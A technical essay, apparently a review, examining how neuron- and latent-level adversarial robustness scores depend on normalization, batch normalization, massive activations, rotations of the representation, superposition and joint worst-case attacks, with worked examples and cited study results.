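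Normalizing by the standard deviation or the mean makes rarely active units look fragile. A unit that outputs 1 on a small fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of p and a standard deviation of about √p. If p is one in 10,000, an adversarial shift of 0.1 equals ten standard deviations or a thousand times the mean, although it is only a tenth of the unit's normal active value.

A unit that never activates has a standard deviation of zero, and near-dead units also make the ranking unreliable. When Suri and Evans attacked adversarially trained networks through one unit at a time, attack success fell as they moved down their sensitivity ranking until about the 400th of 512 units, then followed no clear pattern. They attribute the change to features with almost no variance.

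Adding a small constant to the denominator, a common fix, makes the score depend on the unit's scale again. With a constant of 0.01, a unit whose shift and standard deviation are both 0.001 scores 0.09. Rescaling the unit by 100 raises its score to 0.91.

The sparse unit does well when activations are normalized by the maximum, because its maximum is as high as the dense unit's. But the maximum comes from a single input and can only rise as the dataset grows.

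The product of a unit's shift and its readout weight is the change that the unit alone can cause in a class score. For deeper layers, a gradient can replace the weight. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) selects units to remove by multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Rescaling cancels in that product as well.

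A latent's weight in a linear classifier isn't enough to determine how much it changes the classifier's score. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) selected latents whose values changed strongly and consistently when they reworded or reformatted a prompt, and compared each with a latent that had a similar weight in a linear safety classifier. In a Gemma model, the selected latents changed the classifier's score by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.022 for the others. In a Llama model, the averages were 0.370 and 0.022.

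The product also has two limitations. It is zero for any unit that doesn't affect the readout, however easily an adversary can change that unit's activation. It also grows tenfold if every class score is multiplied by ten, even though no prediction changes, so comparing networks requires dividing the product by a measure of scale, such as the gap between the top two class scores.

Optimizing a score can expose gaps in it. Suri and Evans first tried to train a network directly on their sensitivity measure, normalized by subtracting the unit's mean activation and dividing by the activation's standard deviation. Training tended to inflate the class scores or shrink the weights to tiny values, so they switched to a different penalty.

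A large shift can also come from a change that all units share. According to *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), attacks that failed to change a classifier's answer lowered the activations of all neurons. If every activation in the representation layer falls by 20%, every unit shifts, but the order of the class scores stays the same, apart from the effect of any constants the readout adds.

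The right normalizer depends on what the score is meant to measure. The standard deviation works for measuring a feature's correlation with the label, as long as near-dead units are left out, and the readout weight works for measuring a unit's effect on the network's answer.

### Division by a small activation

Dividing by the clean value looks natural, since it gives a percentage change. Zhang and colleagues do this to remove differences in magnitude between layers. Their sensitivity ratio averages

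‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖F(x)‖₁

over images, where F(x) is a channel's output on the clean image and F(x′) its output on the adversarial one. They computed it before and after each ReLU in VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8.

| Layer | Standard, before ReLU | Standard, after ReLU | Adversarially trained, before ReLU | Adversarially trained, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
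| 10 | 1.18 | 9.96 | 0.42 | 2.52 |
| 12 | 1.54 | 20.59 | 0.89 | 4.05 |
| 13 | 1.88 | 15.83 | 0.66 | 8.24 |

A ReLU can't increase the distance between two numbers. It leaves the distance unchanged if both are positive, reduces it to zero if both are negative, and shrinks it if they have opposite signs. The ratio can therefore rise only if its denominator falls, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ReLU layers amplify the error.

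For example, suppose a channel has two positions, with values before the ReLU of −1 and 0.1 on the clean image and −0.7 and 1.1 on the adversarial one. The total change is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, and the absolute clean values sum to 1.1, so the ratio of change to clean size is 1.18. The ReLU turns the clean values into 0 and 0.1 and the adversarial ones into 0 and 1.1. This reduces the change to 1.0 but the clean size to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 10.

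Averaging over images makes this worse. If the ratio is 0.5 on 99 images and 950 on one image where the channel barely activates, the average is about 10. This may explain why the ratios after the ReLU are erratic. As the budget grows from 1 to 8 in the standard network's twelfth layer, the ratio before the ReLU climbs steadily from 0.83 to 1.54. After the ReLU, it rises from 5.43 to 20.60, then fluctuates between 17 and 21.

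Measuring before or after the ReLU also changes how the layers rank. In the adversarially trained network, layer 12 has a higher ratio than layer 13 before the ReLU and a lower one after it. The standard network shows the opposite pattern. The adversarially trained network has the lower ratio throughout, which supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that this training makes units less sensitive, but the difference in these three layers ranges from 1.7-fold to 5.1-fold.

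### Centring and the sign

A feature's distance from a sign flip depends on where zero lies, and a ReLU output is never negative. Suppose a unit outputs 1.2 on cats and 0.2 on everything else. A classifier that used the sign would label every image a cat, and no attack could flip it. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.7, gives 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for other images, so the sign then separates them.

Subtracting the mean has a different effect because it moves the zero point. Only one CIFAR-10 image in ten is a cat, so the unit's mean is 0.3, and centring gives 0.9 for cats and −0.1 for the rest. An adversary who can shift the unit by 0.2 in either direction can then flip its sign on every image that isn't a cat. If zero were midway between the two values, the same adversary couldn't flip the sign on any image.

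Averages such as usefulness are less sensitive. Subtracting a constant c from f lowers the average of y·f by c times the average label, so it has no effect when the two classes are equally common. When the task is to tell cats from everything else, the average label is −0.8, and without centring, a feature that always equals −1 would have a usefulness of 0.8 despite carrying no information. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by requiring every feature to have mean zero.

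Latents in a sparse autoencoder are either on or off, so a score can use that instead of the sign. Rescaling a ReLU latent never switches it on or off, but rescaling a TopK latent can, because TopK keeps only the latents with the largest values. The autoencoder's designers therefore need to fix the scale. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for example, sets the length of each latent's decoder column, the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction, to one.

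An on/off score still depends on the cutoff. Huang and colleagues found that as TopK autoencoders kept more latents, rare latents survived paraphrasing less often, while reconstructions became more accurate.

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides a latent's response by the change in the language model's own activations. This helps distinguish a fragile latent from one that faithfully follows a large change in the model. The paper notes that the choice between its two autoencoder variants depends on whether the raw or the divided response matters.

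### Batch normalization

Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which subtracts each unit's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned constant β. When the network is in use, the mean and standard deviation are constants saved from training. Without γ, a raw shift measured after this step would already be in units of standard deviations. A gain of 5 makes the shift five times as large, but smaller weights after the ReLU can cancel the effect on the network's output.

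To save a step, engineers often fold batch normalization into the convolution before it by multiplying the convolution's weights by γ divided by the standard deviation and adjusting its bias. The network still computes the same function, but the convolution's output changes. Suppose that before folding, the output has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and an adversary can shift it by 2. Suppose also that the normalization's scale γ is 1 and its offset β is 0. On an image with a clean value of 11, the shift is 18% of the clean value. After folding, the clean value is 0.5 and the shift is 1, or 200%. Measured in standard deviations of the output, the shift is 1 both before and after folding.

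Many versions of VGG-16 have batch normalization between each convolution and its ReLU. If Zhang and colleagues used one of these versions, part of the jump in their ratio could come from the mean that batch normalization subtracts. The change in the denominator would still cause the jump, because batch normalization's rescaling cancels in the ratio.

Batch normalization also affects which features a network learns. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) argues that batch normalization makes classifiers less robust. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) finds that it makes networks rely more on non-robust features.

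Rescaling is harmless only if the outgoing weights compensate for it. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took a network with fragile features and trained only the gains and constants of its batch-normalization layers on adversarial examples, leaving all other weights unchanged. This was enough to give the network moderate robustness on CIFAR-10, but the same procedure failed with random features.

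### Very large activations in transformers

Most language models are transformers, which normalize each token's whole activation vector at once. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, RMSNorm, which replaces a vector h of d coordinates with √d·h/‖h‖. Doubling the whole vector doesn't change the output, but doubling one coordinate shrinks all the others in the output. The rescaling symmetry for single units therefore doesn't hold for the vector that enters this step.

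The main problem is a small number of enormous values, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as nearly constant and occurring at fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a peak of 17,536 in the small language model Pythia-410M, compared with 378 in a version with a gate added to its attention layers.

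Such peaks seem to have little to do with how well a model works. Sun and colleagues trained language models with about seven billion parameters under different settings. One had a peak of 92 and a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.0. Another, trained without weight decay, had a peak of 12,275 and a perplexity of 10.4. These models were trained separately and are not exact rescalings of one another, but they show how much training settings can change activation scale.

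Massive activations distort the usual normalizers. Suppose a coordinate equals 17,536 on one token in 1,000 and has a standard deviation of 1 on the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 554. A shift of 1 on an ordinary token, divided by 554, scores about 0.002, so the coordinate looks almost perfectly robust. Leaving out the first token and the delimiters would bring the score most of the way back to 1.

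A very large coordinate also reduces the effect of shifts in the others. RMSNorm leaves a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each of size 1, unchanged. If one coordinate rises to 3,818, the peak in Sun and colleagues' baseline model, normalization shrinks all the others to 0.017. A small shift in an ordinary coordinate before normalization then has about a sixtieth of its usual effect on the next layer. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that the scale of the vector also controls how much gradient passes back through the normalization during training. It is therefore safer to measure shifts after the normalization than before it.

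Even then, the ranking can depend on whether RMSNorm's learned gains are folded into the next weight matrix. RMSNorm usually includes a gain for each coordinate, which Sun and colleagues omit because that matrix can absorb it. If two coordinates have gains of 0.1 and 2, folding changes the ratio of their raw shifts by a factor of 20.

### How much do rankings change in practice?

No published study seems to have ranked features by robustness under several normalizers and measured how much the order changed. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Fujiwara, 2023) ranks neurons with several perturbation-based measures, but its purpose is to help people explore a network visually.

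The closest evidence comes from pruning, which removes unimportant units to make a network smaller. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, switched off units of the image classifier ResNet32 one at a time and recorded how much the loss changed. They then tested how well cheaper scores reproduced this order across layers, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. These are their results on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

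| Importance score | Not normalized | Divided by the layer's maximum | Standardized within the layer | Divided by the layer's L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | −0.247 | 0.115 | 0.335 | 0.433 |
| Molchanov and colleagues' score | −0.157 | 0.457 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.492 |

Without normalization, two of the scores rank units slightly worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the choice of normalizer changed which method performed best. Optimal Brain Apoptosis performed best with maximum normalization, Molchanov and colleagues' score with standardization, and weight magnitude with the L2 norm.

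These normalizers apply to all of a layer's scores together, so they change how scores compare between layers but not their order within a layer. Molchanov and colleagues' score needed this normalization even though rescaling a single unit does not change the score. A robustness score that is invariant to rescaling might also not be comparable across layers.

The missing comparison of normalizers would need little computation. Dividing a feature by a positive constant doesn't change which perturbation moves it most, so researchers could run the attacks once, record how far each feature moves, and compute the ranking under every normalizer from the same data.

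## Is a single neuron the right thing to score?

Rescaling stretches or shrinks each axis of a layer separately. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of units, and a linear readout can cancel this change too. The classifier's answers then stay the same, but its features become different functions with different robustness scores.

### Rotating the representation layer

Let h be the activation vector of the representation layer, and suppose the readout computes the class scores Wh + b. A rotation matrix Q turns a vector without changing its length, and its transpose Qᵀ turns the vector back. If we define new features r = Qh and new readout weights WQᵀ, the class scores are

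WQᵀr + b = WQᵀQh + b = Wh + b.

Every input gets the same scores as before, so the network's accuracy and adversarial examples are unchanged. The standard definitions give no reason to prefer h to r. Ilyas and colleagues place no limit on which functions count as features, so both versions are valid descriptions of the same classifier.

In the two-coordinate example, x1 is a robust feature, with a robust usefulness of 0.566, and x2 is a non-robust one, at −0.707. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

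- r1 = (x1 + x2)/√2
- r2 = (x1 − x2)/√2

with the sign of r2 chosen so that it points to the right class. The average of y·r1 is (1 + 0.1)/√2 = 0.778. Both coordinates contain the label, so the average of x1·x2 is 0.1, and the variance of r1 is (2 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.1)/2 = 1.11. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.054 and its usefulness 0.778/1.054 = 0.738. The weight vector still has length one, so an L2 budget of 0.2 costs 0.2/1.054 = 0.190, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.548. The same steps give 0.457 for r2.

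Rotating the axes by 45 degrees removes the non-robust feature but loses no information, since x2 equals (r1 − r2)/√2. A smaller rotation, of 6 degrees in one direction or 18 in the other, is enough to remove it, and in about three quarters of all rotations neither axis has negative robust usefulness.

Rotating the features leaves the classifier just as fragile. If the noise is Gaussian, the best linear classifier uses the sign of x1 + 10·x2, which is right on 92.1% of clean inputs and 49.7% of attacked ones. In the rotated features, the same sum is 7.78·r1 − 6.36·r2. Someone who scored r1 and r2 would find two robust features in a classifier that performs no better than chance under attack. Both features contain the large coordinate x1, but the readout subtracts one from the other, which cancels most of x1 and leaves a large weight on x2.

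The result also depends on whether we normalize before or after rotating. If we first divide x1 and x2 by their standard deviations and then rotate by 45 degrees, the new features s1 and s2 are proportional to x1 + 10·x2 and x1 − 10·x2.

| Feature | Usefulness | Loss under attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.707 | 0.141 | 0.566 |
| x2 | 0.707 | 1.414 | −0.707 |
| r1 (rotated) | 0.738 | 0.190 | 0.548 |
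| r2 (rotated) | 0.667 | 0.210 | 0.457 |
| s1 (standardized, then rotated) | 0.816 | 0.821 | −0.004 |
| s2 (standardized, then rotated) | 0 | 1.421 | −1.421 |

Each pair carries the same information, but depending on the pair, the layer has one robust and one non-robust feature, two robust features, or one borderline and one useless feature.

### Robust information in a non-robust unit

A unit can also be "useful and non-robust" even if none of the features it combines is both. Goh showed this by blending a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

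Suppose feature R has a usefulness of 0.8 and loses 0.2 under attack, while feature N has no usefulness and loses 3. Both have variance one, they are uncorrelated, and their weight vectors are at right angles. Consider a unit that gets 90% of its variance from R and 10% from N. Its usefulness is √0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76. Under attack it loses √(0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 3²) = 0.97, so its robust usefulness is −0.21. The unit counts as useful and non-robust, even though all of its usefulness comes from R, which keeps a usefulness of at least 0.6 under any permitted perturbation.

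Goh called this a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow it, but replied that such blends can't explain their experiments. In one version of their relabelling experiment, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every perturbed cat a "dog". If the fragile features were all blends like Goh's, the perturbation would have changed only the useless part N. The robust part R would still have indicated a cat, so a network trained on these images would have learned to associate cat features with the label "dog" and failed on ordinary test images.

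The classifier was right on 43.7% of test images for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and on 64.4% for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. When labels were chosen at random, so that the robust features were merely uninformative, the figures were 63.3% and 87.9%. We would expect this gap if the robust features misled the classifier when labels followed a fixed rule.

The reply successfully defends the claim that images contain fragile patterns with real predictive value. But it doesn't help someone interpret a score of −0.21 for one unit, because the experiment can't show whether that unit is a blend.

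Springer and colleagues give a reason to expect mixing. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a whole dog. To test this, they trained a classifier on perturbed, randomly relabelled images, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then built test images on which only robust features should be informative. For each original image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's representation layer responded to it as it did to the original.

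If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifier should have scored no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 21% to 23% of the images made with adversarially trained networks. Some robust information might have leaked into its training set, so Springer and colleagues also trained a second classifier with labels assigned by a fixed rule, which makes robust features misleading. The second classifier scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%.

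These results concern whole classifiers, and the study did not check whether individual units carry both kinds of information. But if the fragile pattern is part of the robust one, a unit that responds to the whole dog will usually respond to the nose too, and no single score will describe both responses.

### The case that the axes are arbitrary

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, also questioned whether single units are special. It looked for the images that most strongly activated a given unit, a common way to work out what the unit detects. It then did the same for random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the units in a layer. In a digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit.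 The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. This was based on visual inspection of a few rows of images, without a count of how many directions were interpretable.

The argument is exact for transformers. Each layer uses weight matrices to read from a shared vector, called the residual stream, and to add its output back to it. With RMSNorm, once the learned gains are folded into the next matrices, the only other operation on the stream is division by the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the stream by any rotation Q, multiply every matrix that writes to it by Q and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, and get the same output for every input.

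This has a practical use in quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantization works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotate the stream with a matrix whose entries all have the same size, which removes these outliers by spreading each large value evenly over all coordinates. They could then store the weights and activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 4 bits per number and keep 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

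The same rotation would erase a ranking of coordinates by robustness. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, except one that jumps to 3,818 on one token in 1,000 and so has a standard deviation of about 121. If an adversary can move the vector by 1 in any direction, the shift divided by the standard deviation is 0.008 for this coordinate and 1 for the others, so it looks 121 times as robust. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, but it spreads the jump across the coordinates, adding or subtracting about 60 in each. Every coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 and scores 0.47.

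### The case that the axes matter

The transformer argument fails wherever a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which linear changes made before a nonlinearity σ can be made up for afterwards. Formally, they look for the invertible matrices A for which there is another invertible matrix B with

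σ(Au) = Bσ(u) for every vector u.

For ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and for the sigmoid, the allowed matrices also do no more than reorder and rescale the units.

A small example shows why a rotation is not on the list. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we apply the 45-degree change of axes first, the vectors become (0, 1.41) and (−0.71, 2.12), and ReLU turns them into (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.12). To undo the rotation, a matrix B would have to send both back to (1, 0). But the second is 1.5 times the first, so any matrix that sends the first to (1, 0) sends the second to (1.5, 0).

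Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small CIFAR-10 network. They transformed the channels before a ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

There is also evidence that training puts recognizable concepts on the axes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer on images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions labelled as that concept. When they randomly rotated the layer's axes, the units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations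 via Network Dissection* (2017) reports the same effect in AlexNets trained on two other image collections.

This is better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues had, because it comes from a fixed test applied to every unit. Many directions can pass the easier test of having top images that look similar. But Bau and colleagues measured agreement with human concepts rather than robustness, and they point out that the rotated layer is exactly as good for classification as the original.

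Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on newer networks and found that the effect depends on the nonlinearity. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. When they removed the ReLU from the outputs they were examining, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number. The networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, as we would expect if their axes meant little.

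The choice of axes for the residual stream makes no difference to what the model can compute, yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some axes behave differently from the rest in trained models. In a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how often a set of numbers contains extreme values and equals 3 for a Gaussian. If features lay in random directions, the coordinates of each activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations.

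The architecture did not cause the extreme values. Elhage and colleagues switched to a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They rotated the finished model, and its prediction error hardly changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, supports this with a 12-million-parameter language model that had no special axes in its stream when trained with plain gradient descent.

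### What this means for different layers

A layer has a privileged basis if its architecture singles out a set of axes. In the residual stream, only the training algorithm singles out axes, which is a much weaker reason to score along them.

| Where the activations come from | Changes that new weights can fully absorb | Is a unit more than an arbitrary direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU or GELU | reordering, plus positive rescaling for ReLU | yes |
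| Inside a transformer's feed-forward block | reordering and some rescaling | yes |
| Layer output with no nonlinearity before the next linear layer | any invertible matrix | no |
| Transformer residual stream with RMSNorm | any rotation | no, though training leaves marks on the axes |
| Value vectors within one attention head | any invertible matrix | no |

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into these differences while building their method. They could fold the rotation of the residual stream into the weights in advance, and do the same for the value vectors, which carry information between tokens. But in the feed-forward block a nonlinearity acts on each unit, so they had to add a step that performs the rotation every time the model runs.

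The two arguments apply to different sides of an image classifier's representation layer. Its units are usually ReLU outputs, so the way the network computes them privileges the axes. The readout that follows can use any combination of the units equally well. A unit's score therefore describes a real component of the network, one that switches on or off, but the classifier may not rely on that unit's signal by itself, as in the sum 7.78·r1 − 6.36·r2.

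Privileged axes also don't guarantee that another training run would put the same features on them. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connection could mix units freely, but accuracy fell by up to about 10 percentage points at most layers when the connection could only reorder and rescale them. Differences in order and scale therefore explain much of the difference between the two networks, but not all of it.

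### Do learned dictionaries settle the question?

Perhaps no set of perpendicular axes is the right one, because a layer may hold more features than it has units (the superposition hypothesis). If most features are inactive on most inputs, a network can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly. In a layer with 20 units and 100 features, any rotation can line up at most 20 of the features with the axes.

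An adversary can also exploit overlap between features. Suppose 100 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, and the adversary has an L2 budget of 0.2 to divide among the features' strengths. Raising each of the 100 by 0.02 uses the whole budget. Each one adds only 0.002 to the target's apparent strength, but together they add 0.2, as much as raising the target itself by 0.2. The best attack raises both the target and the other features, which adds about 0.28.

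Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored, and in one comparison the ordinary network's features overlapped about twice as much as the robust network's.

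The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in the image classifier ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the activations of robust networks might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from toy models and vision transformers, and states that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

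If features do overlap in this way, the latents of a sparse autoencoder seem better to score than units. The autoencoder can learn many more directions than the layer has units, and they needn't be perpendicular. But which directions it learns depends partly on chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the latents to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this measure, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared in the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents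 appeared in just one. Many unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a sensible-looking explanation doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only output directions. Their autoencoders were also smaller, which Paulo and Belrose had found to increase overlap. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Longer training helped only up to a point, and 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

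Those unstable latents are more than noise, because although each one rarely reappears, together they occupy nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. They also recovered the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it from run to run, and a given latent there reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

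The rotation problem also arises inside the dictionary. If x1 and x2 spanned such a plane, one run might learn x1 and x2 and yield a non-robust feature, while another might learn r1 and r2 and yield none. This objection applies less to scores for latents that reappear in nearly every run. Those latents also cover most of what matters to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents, unstable ones had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones.

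Choosing a more stable type of autoencoder only partly solves the problem. In the same study, ReLU autoencoders with about 62 latents active at a time had almost no unstable latents, but they captured 83.3% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89.2% for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active. A dictionary can be reproducible partly because it leaves out the parts of the space where the choice of axes is ambiguous. For those parts, it is better to score the subspace than any one latent, because different runs recover the same subspace.

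## Does a feature's score predict how the whole network fails?

Adding up the robustness scores of a layer's features doesn't tell us how far an adversary can move a class score, even if we know every feature's exact worst case, in sensible units and along stable axes. Each feature has its own worst perturbation, and an adversary can apply only one perturbation to an image.

### Separate and joint worst cases

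In a two-class problem, let the readout compute the weighted sum Σ wᵢ·fᵢ(x). For every input,

inf over δ of Σ y·wᵢ·fᵢ(x + δ) ≥ Σ inf over δ of y·wᵢ·fᵢ(x + δ)

The left side uses the same δ for all the features, while the right side uses the worst δ for each feature separately. The sum of the separate worst cases is therefore at most the worst case of the sum, so adding exact scores makes the network look at least as fragile as it is.

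Suppose a class score is the sum of two features, x and −x, each with a readout weight of 1. If an adversary can change x by ε, each feature can shift by ε, and the sizes of those shifts add up to 2ε. But the two features always sum to zero, so the class score doesn't change.

Features with tiny shifts can also do a lot of damage together. If a hundred features each move by 0.01 in the same direction, and each has a readout weight of 1, the class score moves by 1. The total depends on how the features overlap and on the perturbation set:

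| A hundred features, each with shift 0.01 and weight 1 | Shift of the class score |
|---|---|
| Fifty copies of x and fifty of −x | 0 |
| Each reads its own pixel, L2 budget of 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Each reads its own pixel, L∞ budget of 0.01 | 1 |
| A hundred copies of x | 1 |

The L∞ row is a version of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which attributed classifiers' vulnerability to the way many tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) calls this accumulation the mark of adversarial noise. Random noise does much less harm because most of its changes cancel. If each of the hundred pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the class score typically moves by about 0.1. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial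 Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as images got larger, across many datasets and architectures. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

For linear features, we can compute the joint worst case exactly by adding the weight vectors before taking the norm. The class score moves by at most ε‖Σ wᵢaᵢ‖′. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives exact guarantees of this kind for linear classifiers whose features each depend on only a few pixels.

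In the two-coordinate example, the best linear classifier uses x1 + 10·x2, and a budget of 0.2 can move that sum by at most 0.2 × √101 = 2.01. Adding the separate worst-case shifts of x1 and x2, multiplied by their weights, gives 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. In the rotated features, the same classifier is 7.78·r1 − 6.36·r2, and the weighted shifts add up to 2.83. Rotating the axes therefore changes the sum of the separate worst cases, even though the joint worst case is still 2.01.

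In practice, scores usually come from attacks, which understate each feature's shift. Adding the shifts overstates the total, so the sum of measured shifts could be too high or too low.

### The same feature can be harmless or harmful

Whether a feature's shift matters depends on how the network combines that feature with others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies this in small linear networks that compress evidence about many classes into fewer dimensions. The best L2 attack for turning class j into class k changes each input in proportion to how closely that input's direction inside the network lines up with the difference between the two classes' readout weights. PGD found nearly the same perturbations (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

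When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction at right angles to the others. None of a thousand attacks then changed the network's answer without changing the true class. In another test, one class had a direction at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a feature may be robust or brittle depending on its angle to the decision. A single number per feature can't represent this, because the relevant angle changes with the pair of classes.

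The evidence is weaker for real images. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the angles between the classes' readout weights predicted how attacks changed the other class scores, with a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

In one case, labels on single features did predict something about the network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a toy model whose data contained 70 features that were non-robust by design. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, even when an ordinary network kept every feature. But the people who built the data assigned the labels, and the result concerns what training removes, so it doesn't show that measured scores predict how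 a finished network fails.

### Sensitivity on the output side

Activation shift measures how far the input can move a unit. Suri and Evans's measure is how far the unit alone would have to move to change the prediction: in the representation layer, the gap between two class scores divided by the difference in readout weights. The rival class that needs the smallest change counts, and a small value means high sensitivity. (The change may also be impossible, for instance if a ReLU unit at 0.3 would have to fall by 0.5.)

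A unit can be sensitive on one side and not on the other. Suppose the right class leads its only rival by 2:

| Unit | Largest shift the adversary can cause | Difference in readout weights | Change needed to flip the answer | Share of the gap the unit can close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 30% |
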